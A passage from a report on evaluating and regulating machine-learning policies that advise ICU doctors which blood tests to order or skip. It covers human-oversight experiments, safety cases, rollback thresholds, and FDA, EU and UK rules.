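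Advice to skip other measurements raises the same problem, because nobody finds out whether a prediction was right if the measurement isn't taken. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial with 1,930 hospital admissions in which software suggested when doctors could let patients sleep instead of having nurses check their vital signs overnight. The software correctly predicted normal vital signs 84% of the time and abnormal ones 70% of the time.

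A hospital can recover some of the missing feedback by keeping a silent group during live use, as the SmartAlert study did, or by running a random sample of the omitted tests, using leftover blood where possible. If it runs 300 of 6,000 omitted tests (5%) and none of the results is dangerous, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous results among the omitted tests is 1%.

### When ICU doctors receive unsafe advice

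Requiring a clinician to make the final decision doesn't show that clinicians will catch bad recommendations. Regulators may require this oversight, and developers often cite it in response to worries about such errors.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 ICU doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for each. A screen then showed a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system but written by the researchers, and the doctor could revise the doses. Four of the recommendations were safe, and two were unsafe because they gave far too much or too little of a drug. Finally, the doctors said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation.

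The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (95% interval 75% to 91%) and didn't stop the other 13 or so. The abstract gives 92%, but that figure also counts cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion. Asking for help is a safeguard when a senior doctor is available, but the experiment didn't test whether the senior doctor would have rejected the advice.

Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 5% of a system's recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, about 87% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Some refusals of safe recommendations may have been reasonable, because doctors gave very different doses to the same patient even before seeing any advice. The safety labels were also open to dispute. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a companion study, reports 93% agreement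 with the labels when other doctors tried out the cases.

Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half of the doctors, recorded 37% more glances at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe. The doctors did not look more at its explanations, or go back to the chart and monitor to find out what was wrong. This weakens the case for treating ExOSITO's visible forecast as a safeguard. In 38 of the unsafe cases, the nurse then argued for the recommendation, and two junior doctors accepted it.

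The experiment made errors easier to catch than they would be on a ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, a third of all recommendations were unsafe, and there was no time pressure. The doctors had already committed to a dose, and the researchers asked them each time whether they would stop the machine. However, clinicians on a ward have colleagues and several chances to correct a dose.

Suppose a policy wrongly advised against an important test on 1 in 100 patient-days, and clinicians caught 83% of these errors. A unit with 16 patients would have about ten uncorrected errors a year. Clinicians would probably catch a smaller share of these errors in practice, because a doctor can see that a dose is extreme but has to think of a missing test without a prompt.

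*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on advice about what not to do. The researchers wrote six difficult cases from real patients and asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose a treatment for the next four hours. Five experts had rated every option beforehand. Each physician received one type of advice from a real model, with one case left without advice for comparison.

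| Advice | Physicians chose a best-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a neighbouring treatment, for example accepting the fluid plan but changing the vasopressor. This result supports human oversight, but none of the three types of advice led to significantly better decisions than no advice.

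The model's warnings against treatments are the closest parallel to a "do not order" recommendation. When the model wrongly warned against good treatments, physicians chose those treatments 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without the warning. They seem to have rejected the treatments without considering whether the warning was right. An ordering policy also leaves less room for compromise than a dosing policy, since a clinician can set a dose halfway between their own choice and the model's but can only do a test, skip it or delay it.

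In the usual evaluation, using weighted importance sampling on 6,928 past patients, the model's estimated value was higher than clinicians' overall. It was lower than theirs in patients with many abnormal results, though not significantly. Sivaraman and colleagues chose difficult cases for this reason, so their percentages don't apply to routine patients.

Clinicians can also reject good advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), five participants judged a sepsis system by whether it agreed with their own practice, and one reported "rapidly losing faith" in it after it gave advice that contradicted their training. A clinician who trusts only advice they already agree with gains little from the system and is poorly protected when both are wrong.

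Human oversight therefore reduces the risk from bad advice, but the evidence doesn't show that it is enough. Neither experiment examined advice to skip a blood test. A hospital could study this by giving clinicians simulated patients over several days, with a long run of sound advice followed by a "do not order" for a lactate the patient needs. It should compare these clinicians with a group that receives no advice, because clinicians sometimes forget the test on their own.

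### Supervised use and rollback

After a silent trial and a simulation, the hospital can show the advice to a small group of clinicians. DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for this stage, early clinical studies of AI decision support. CONSORT-AI covers reports of randomised trials, and SPIRIT-AI covers their protocols. Joshi and colleagues note that researchers following any of the three should report their design and evaluation choices in the context of the clinical use. For an ordering policy, a useful report would include how often clinicians followed each type of advice, their reasons for overruling it, and every change to the software during the study.

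The hospital could release the policy's advice in stages, first displaying only suggestions to add a test, because each accepted suggestion produces a result that shows whether the test was worthwhile. It could then allow "do not order" advice for one low-risk test in stable patients, with a limit on how long the test can go unrepeated. It could extend "do not order" advice to lactate or blood gases last, if at all.

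Randomised trials are still needed, because software can do harm even when its predictions are good. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data but worsened patients' outcomes in use. Randomised trials are rare, however. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) counts only 86 randomised evaluations of machine learning in real clinical settings worldwide up to 2024.

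A trial would usually randomise whole units or periods of time, because a clinician who has seen the advice for one patient may apply it to the next. Rare harm would be hard to detect. A trial would need about 23,500 independent patient-days in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful omissions from 1 to 2 per 1,000 patient-days. Most trials will therefore have to measure something more common, such as the time from the first sign of shock to the first lactate result.

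The hospital should decide in advance what would make it switch the advice off (a rollback). The American Medical Association asks whether a tool has a defined plan for monitoring, updates and telling users, but the plan also needs a numerical threshold for rollback. For example, a hospital might tolerate one harmful omission per 1,000 patient-days and withdraw the policy if it sees two in the first 500 patient-days. A policy with exactly the tolerated rate would have a 9% chance of being withdrawn, and one with ten times that rate would have a 96% chance.

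Other triggers should lead the hospital to suspend the advice before patients are harmed. These could include a failed data feed, a dangerous result from a sampled test that the software had judged unnecessary, or clinicians beginning to accept almost every recommendation to omit a test within seconds. The hospital also has to be able to return to working without the software. Switching it off could be dangerous if the hospital has deleted its old order sets or if new doctors have never chosen blood tests without it.

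### What one trial can say about later versions

Developers update software far more often than hospitals can run trials. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, work out when an old trial can still say something about a new version. Their method reuses the outcomes of trial patients for whom the new version would have given the same output. It rests on three main assumptions:

- With the same output, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome.
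- When the software gives a neutral output, such as no alert, clinicians act as they would without it.
- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum.

Suppose a trial tested advice to skip a blood count whenever the predicted chance of a stable result exceeded 90%. A new version that requires 95% would give this advice to fewer patients. The trial still has data on patients like those who would no longer receive it, because the control group received no advice. A version that requires only 80% would give the advice to patients who never received it in the trial, so their outcomes with it are unknown.

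The method then gives a range. Suppose the new version performs as well as the old one on the chosen measure and gives familiar output for 90% of patients, of whom 99% had no late-recognised deterioration. For the other 10%, that share could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall figure lies between 89.1% and 99.1%. This range is too wide to approve the update, but a new trial should study the 10% of patients for whom the output is unfamiliar.

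The first assumption is doubtful for an ordering policy. Clinicians may check a more accurate policy less often, so the same wrong "do not order" could do more harm when it comes from the better version. The second assumption fails if clinicians read a blank space beside "lactate" as advice to skip the test. Chen and Oberst show that a trial can test both assumptions if it includes two models of different quality. If the assumptions hold, patients for whom both models give the same advice should do no worse with the better model, and patients for whom both give the neutral output should have the same outcomes with either.

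They therefore recommend putting more than one model in the original trial. A hospital testing an ordering policy could include a cautious version and a bolder one, which would also widen the range of advice the trial covers. The bolder version would first have to pass its own silent trial. The original trial's results would still apply only while patients and practice stayed similar to those in the trial.

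## The safety case and the regulatory requirements

A hospital must decide whether its evidence justifies showing the policy's advice on a ward. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that other people can check it. The evidence may include a hazard table, estimates from old records, a silent-trial log and the results of a simulation with clinicians.

### Claim, argument, evidence and doubt

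*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given task. The nuclear industry used safety cases first, and other dangerous British industries, including the railways, adopted them later.

The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the advice reaches the ward before the morning round". The evidence is what the team observed, such as a log of 3,000 runs. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, for instance that the trial used the same data feeds at the same time of day as live use would. A doubt, which safety engineers call a defeater, is a reason the claim could be false despite the evidence, for instance that the trial ran in summer, when the laboratory was less busy.

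The system that Sujan and colleagues planned to assess shows why the argument matters. It listens to emergency calls and warns the operator of a possible cardiac arrest. In a Danish trial, the software recognised cardiac arrests better than the operators did, but operators who received its warnings did not improve significantly. Sound evidence about the software therefore did not support a claim about the service that patients received.

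A developer making a safety case has to show that it understood the relevant risks and dealt with them, rather than that it followed a technical standard. Sujan and colleagues concede that developers and regulators usually negotiate what counts as acceptably safe, and they suggest the more modest aim of making the remaining risks explicit.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a procedure for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Researchers at the University of York published it in 2021. According to Festor and colleagues, it is meant to create traceable links between the hazards of the whole system and the requirements the learned component must meet. Each of its six stages produces part of the written argument.

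| Stage | Inputs | Outputs | Example for an ordering policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the setting, the system and the learned component | Safety requirements for the learned component | The policy must not omit lactate for a patient going into shock |
| Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, with a check that they are the right ones | It recommends the test for at least 99% of patients whose next lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L |
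| Data management | The measurable requirements | Data requirements; separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification; a log of how the team made them | Enough patients in shock, with each result timed by when clinicians could see it |
| Model learning | The measurable requirements; development and internal test data | The model, a log of design choices and internal test results | The frozen policy, and the reasons for its cut-off |
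| Verification | The measurable requirements, the model and the verification data | Verification results and a log | The lactate figure for patients the developers never used |
| Deployment | The model, the system's requirements and realistic operating scenarios | Results of tests in the whole system; a log of erroneous behaviour | Silent-trial results, including every failed run |

The safety requirement determines how many patients in shock the verification dataset must contain. To show with 95% confidence that the policy recommends lactate for at least 99% of these patients, the team needs about 300 of them, and the policy must not miss any. If the hospital has only 80, the team has to find more data or openly weaken the requirement.

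Under AMLAS, the AI Clinician study's hazard counts belong to model learning because they came from training data. Verification, which the study lacked, would need the same counts in new patients. Festor and colleagues describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient. Because AMLAS concentrates on the learned component, a team also needs other methods to study how clinicians respond to the advice.

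### A short safety case for an ordering policy

The example below concerns an invented policy in one adult ICU, and its thresholds are invented too.

Version 1.0 is intended to show ICU doctors its advice on the day's blood tests at 07:30 each morning. It may suggest adding any of ten tests, but the only test it may suggest skipping is a repeat blood count. It may do so only if the patient had a blood count in the past 24 hours, is not bleeding or receiving vasopressors, and has not had surgery in the past two days. It places no orders and gives no advice about patients receiving comfort care.

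The top claim of the safety case is that fewer than 1 in 500 suggestions to skip a blood count lead to a harmful omission, and that showing the advice does not make doctors miss more needed tests among the other nine.

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Remaining doubt | Condition that blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software receives correct data on time | Tests of every unit and rule; a timestamp audit; the silent-trial log | A laboratory may change a feed later | A feed failed without an error message, or a rule fires for nobody or everybody without explanation |
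| Suggestions to skip rarely hide a dangerous result | 1,500 silent-trial cases, each from a different patient, in which clinicians ordered the count anyway and none was dangerous | Clinicians also skipped some counts, and those patients have no result | Fewer than 1,500 cases, or one dangerous result |
| One omission does not lead to another | A fixed rule against two skips in a row; a replay of old cases with the skipped results removed | Recorded treatments still reflect the removed results | The rule fails in any replayed case |
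| Doctors who see the advice miss no more needed tests than doctors who don't | A simulation over several days, with wrong advice planted after a long run of good advice | Doctors may be more careful when researchers are watching | Doctors with the advice miss more tests than the agreed margin allows |
| The hospital can detect harm and switch the advice off | A rehearsed switch-off; a random sample of counts that staff run despite the advice | Staff may blame a late diagnosis on the illness | Nobody has the authority to switch it off at night |

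The 1,500 cases come from the earlier rule that *n* clean cases put the upper bound at about 3/*n*. A unit with 16 occupied beds and an average stay of five days treats about 1,170 patients a year. Even if every patient qualified, collecting the evidence for that one row would take more than 15 months, so several hospitals would probably have to share the trial.

The top claim gives no credit for doctors catching errors, because the policy is most likely to be wrong about patients who look stable, and those patients can mislead doctors too. For the same reason, the rows should not be multiplied together. If 1 in 500 suggestions is dangerous and doctors catch 80% of those, multiplying would give only 1 dangerous omission in 2,500 suggestions, which could be too low.

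The table also depends on its authors having thought of every important way to fail. The two hospital teams that analysed antibiotics overlooked omitted doses, so a safety case needs a way to add newly discovered hazards after release. Nobody has published the evidence that ExOSITO would need for a case like this.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She thought they should try to show that it is unsafe.

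A 2006 accident supports her view. A Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger, and Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

Independent review alone is not enough to correct this bias, though defenders of safety cases usually offer it as the remedy. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, which approved the work without checking it properly. The reviewer of an ordering policy needs the raw logs, time to read them and the power to delay release. Developers can be closely involved in making the argument. In the ambulance study, for example, two of the six authors worked for the company that sells the software, as the paper discloses. Developers have to take part because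 they know how the system works, but they shouldn't judge the case.

Searching for counter-evidence is a better remedy. For the blood-count claim, a reviewer could start with every patient who bled within a day after the software would have advised skipping the count, since a random sample of charts would contain few of these patients.

It is hard to tell how many accidents safety cases prevent, because the industries that adopted them also changed much else. Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping them, but shortening them and renaming them "risk cases". A committee that approves software without a written argument can be just as biased, and it leaves a reviewer much less to check.

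### ISO 14971

ISO 14971 is the international risk-management standard for medical devices, and regulators in the US and EU recognise it. The manufacturer defines the intended use, identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and compares the risks with criteria it set in advance. It then reduces unacceptable risks, judges the overall remaining risk, and keeps collecting information once the device is in use.

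The standard ranks safer design first among the ways to reduce a risk, followed by protective measures, then warnings or training. In the INR loop, repeated omissions leave the policy without a recent clotting result. A fixed limit on the time between tests would be a safer design, an alert about the missing result would be a protective measure, and a warning in the manual would be the weakest choice.

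ISO 14971 doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so two manufacturers could follow it correctly and reach different decisions about the same policy. In the standard, "hazard" means a potential source of harm, such as a wrong forecast. The hazards in this report's tables are closer to what the standard terms "hazardous situations".

### When US law treats advice as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the law exempts some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet all four criteria:

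1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians discuss, such as a single laboratory result.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

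Several of the FDA's examples are close to test ordering. The exempt ones must also meet the requirement for independent review.

| Software | Device? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a clinician to a redundant test order and advises stopping it | No | Prevents duplicate testing |
| Lists diagnostic tests in order of priority, based on symptoms | No | Offers options |
| Reads a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel and suggests fluids, sometimes with follow-up tests | No | Offers options |
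| Reads hourly heart rate and oxygen levels to detect deterioration | Yes | Analyses a pattern and supports an urgent decision |
| Reads repeated troponin results over 24 hours to estimate the size of a heart attack | Yes | Analyses a pattern and gives a specific diagnostic result |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis | Yes | Gives a specific diagnostic result and supports an urgent decision |

ExOSITO would probably count as a device because it uses 48 hours of hourly data, including vital signs. Its display could also fail the requirement for independent review. The FDA recommends telling the user about missing or unexpected input values, but ExOSITO fills gaps with averages.

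The FDA also considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the advice. It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. One ordering policy can show, on the same screen, non-urgent advice about tomorrow's creatine kinase in a stable patient and urgent advice about lactate in a patient whose blood pressure is falling.

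The boundary creates an awkward incentive, because a developer could move closer to the exemption by removing the hourly vital signs and using only daily laboratory results. The policy would then lack the falling blood pressure readings that might have prompted a lactate test. Exemption is also not evidence of safety, since a simple checklist of rules could be exempt while containing every unit error described earlier.

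The third criterion is uncertain as well. The FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when software gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software otherwise qualifies. The National Law Review pointed out that, in the 6 January version, the agency doesn't explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. For many routine blood tests, ordering the test and waiting are both reasonable.

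Device developers also need a way to update their products. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer describe future changes in its original application, along with how it will develop and test them and an assessment of their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. A plan for an ordering policy might cover yearly retraining on the same inputs, with a fixed limit on lost lactate orders. A change from advice to automatic orders would be harder to justify including, because it changes what the software is for.

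### Evidence behind authorised devices

The FDA can authorise an AI device before anyone has shown that it benefits patients. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, although they class four of the 34 as retrospective in their own breakdown.

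Only three of the 34 trials had a main outcome that directly concerned patients' health, such as death or serious illness. Another 28 measured accuracy or a substitute for a health outcome. About three quarters enrolled fewer than 500 people, which is too few to rule out rare harms.

The 2.5% probably understates how much testing manufacturers have done, because Abulibdeh and colleagues identified trials through links in FDA summaries and would have missed unlinked or unregistered studies. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI. Since 78% of the devices were for radiology and only three trials concerned treatment guidance, the figures are little help in predicting how a treatment or ordering policy would perform. They do show that a hospital can't assume a trial exists.

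The FDA is now paying for more evidence from routine use. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a US nonprofit that tests medical devices, announced a contract with the agency to monitor AI devices in hospitals. ECRI will analyse 12 months of performance data, publish the results on public dashboards and test some devices itself. Hospital recruitment runs through March 2027. If data collection starts after that, a full year of data won't be ready before spring 2028.

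Dashboards could show a fall in accuracy or large differences between hospitals. They will be less useful for monitoring advice to skip tests unless participating hospitals run some of the skipped tests anyway. They may also not include software that is exempt from device regulation.

### The EU's device rules and AI Act

Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed lactate test could contribute to a death, so the developer of a full ordering policy would find it hard to justify a low class. From class IIa upwards, a notified body (an independent organisation that assesses products) has to examine the device or the manufacturer's quality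 system.

That assessment also determines whether the AI Act's strictest duties for permitted systems apply. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* explains that a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body is high-risk under the Act if it is an AI system or uses one as a safety component. Its developer then has duties concerning risk management, data quality, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight and accuracy. Under the Act, developers are also expected to help users stay aware of automation bias.

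The Act specifically requires developers to address feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. The INR loop can occur in a frozen policy, because the patient's record still changes, so the developer would have to address it under the general duty to manage risks.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates to 8 July 2026, made the change. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July and that the new date applies whether or not technical standards are ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and the rest as still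 in development.

A system already on the market by 2 August 2028 comes under the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although Legal 500 notes separate treatment for systems intended for public authorities. This cutoff gives developers a reason to release a product early and then avoid improving it. A hospital buying a policy in 2028 should ask which rules that version had to meet.

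Some AI Act duties overlap with the device rules. The omnibus allows the EU to limit AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection, partly to avoid duplication, according to the recital on EUR-Lex. Mondaq reports that the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements this affects. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (16 December 2025) would also amend the device rules and the list of product laws that connects them to the AI Act. Developers should therefore check both laws again before relying on the present arrangement.

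ExOSITO's code is public, so a hospital might build its own version. The device rules let health institutions make devices for their own patients under certain conditions, without assessment by a notified body. The AI Act's high-risk duties might then not apply, because they depend on that assessment. The hospital would be both developer and user, which makes independent review of its safety case more important.

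### The UK's two safety standards

England's health service requires safety cases for health software. NHS Digital, then its technology body, issued two standards that, according to Sujan and colleagues, set requirements for risk management, including clinical safety cases. DCB0129 applies to the organisation that makes the software, and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. Both require a hazard log and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. NHS England, which absorbed NHS Digital in 2023, has since been reviewing the standards, so hospitals should work from the current versions.

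Having two standards suits an ordering policy because the developer can show how often the policy omits a test that patients need, but only the hospital knows when its laboratory returns results or who covers the ICU at night. The hospital therefore shouldn't simply copy the developer's safety case. The standards don't replace medical device regulation, which a separate UK agency oversees.

### What the rules leave to hospitals

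None of these rules specifies how many harmful omissions a hospital should tolerate, or how much blood and money avoiding one is worth. Hospitals also have to check local units and thresholds, find out how their clinicians respond to the advice, and decide when to switch the software off. If the software is exempt from US device rules, the hospital may be the only organisation that reviews it before use.

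Published research gives hospitals limited help with monitoring. El Arab and colleagues found that direct evidence from live use came mostly from high-income countries and covered radiology more than other specialties. Hospitals acted on monitoring more readily when they had linked it to a way of correcting problems. For an ordering policy, someone should receive the results of the sampled tests each day and have the authority to stop the advice. Otherwise, a dangerous result might appear in a monthly report without anyone acting on it.

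### From advice to automatic orders

Hospitals can connect the same policy to the ordering system in different ways. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy. It applies them to each task and action separately, so one product can have several levels.

| Level | Meaning | Example for blood tests |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Information | Shows that the last lactate is 26 hours old |
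| A1 | Advice | Recommends a lactate |
| A2 | Action after human confirmation | Prepares a lactate order for a doctor to sign |
| A3 | Limited action without approval of each case | Orders a daily creatinine for stable patients |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Orders tests and adjusts its plan as the patient changes |

Moving from A1 to A2 matters even though a doctor still decides, because the doctor can accept a prepared order with one click but has to write the order when given only advice. Liu and Liu therefore require explicit, informed authorisation for each case before an A2 order goes out. The hospital should test whether doctors read prepared orders, for instance by planting wrong ones in a simulation.

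At A3, the software places orders without anyone approving each one. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, treats drafting orders and placing them as different degrees of agency. It calls for explicit permissions, audit logs and defined points at which the software must hand over to a person, and it recommends human oversight before actions that are serious or hard to reverse. An A3 system would also have trouble meeting the FDA's requirement that software not replace a professional's judgement.

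Software needs stronger evidence of safety when fewer people check its output. Suppose a hospital believes that doctors catch 80% of the software's dangerous suggestions to skip a test. If the hospital removes that check and wants the same level of safety, the software has to make one fifth as many dangerous errors. A limit of 1 in 500 becomes 1 in 2,500, and the number of cases without a dangerous error needed to show that the software meets the limit rises from 1,500 to 7,500.

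Liu and Liu propose an "autonomy safety case", which links the software's authority to evidence from the place where it will work and to the risks that remain. They also propose withholding, downgrading or suspending actions when the conditions that justified them no longer hold. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* argues that even unchanged software can become unsuitable for autonomous use as a patient's condition changes. For example, an automatic creatinine order might be reasonable on Monday, but if the patient goes into shock on Tuesday, the doctor should take back control of all testing.

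The levels fit omissions less well, because software that leaves out a test takes no action. Suppose it prepares an order for six tests at A2, leaving out four others, and a doctor signs it. The doctor has authorised the six tests but may never have considered the four that were left out. A hospital could list the omitted tests beside the prepared order and ask the doctor to confirm any omission that could delay urgent treatment. It should also treat cancelling a recurring test as an action that needs approval.

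*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* instead assigns tasks to four tiers and leaves those with high stakes, weak verifiability or urgent consequences to physicians. Skipping a lactate in a patient who may be going into shock would be left to a physician because it meets all three conditions. Adding a creatinine to blood that staff are already drawing meets none of them. Liu and Liu stress that greater autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate. Nobody has yet tested whether different hospitals would assign the same software to the same level, or whether using the levels improves care.
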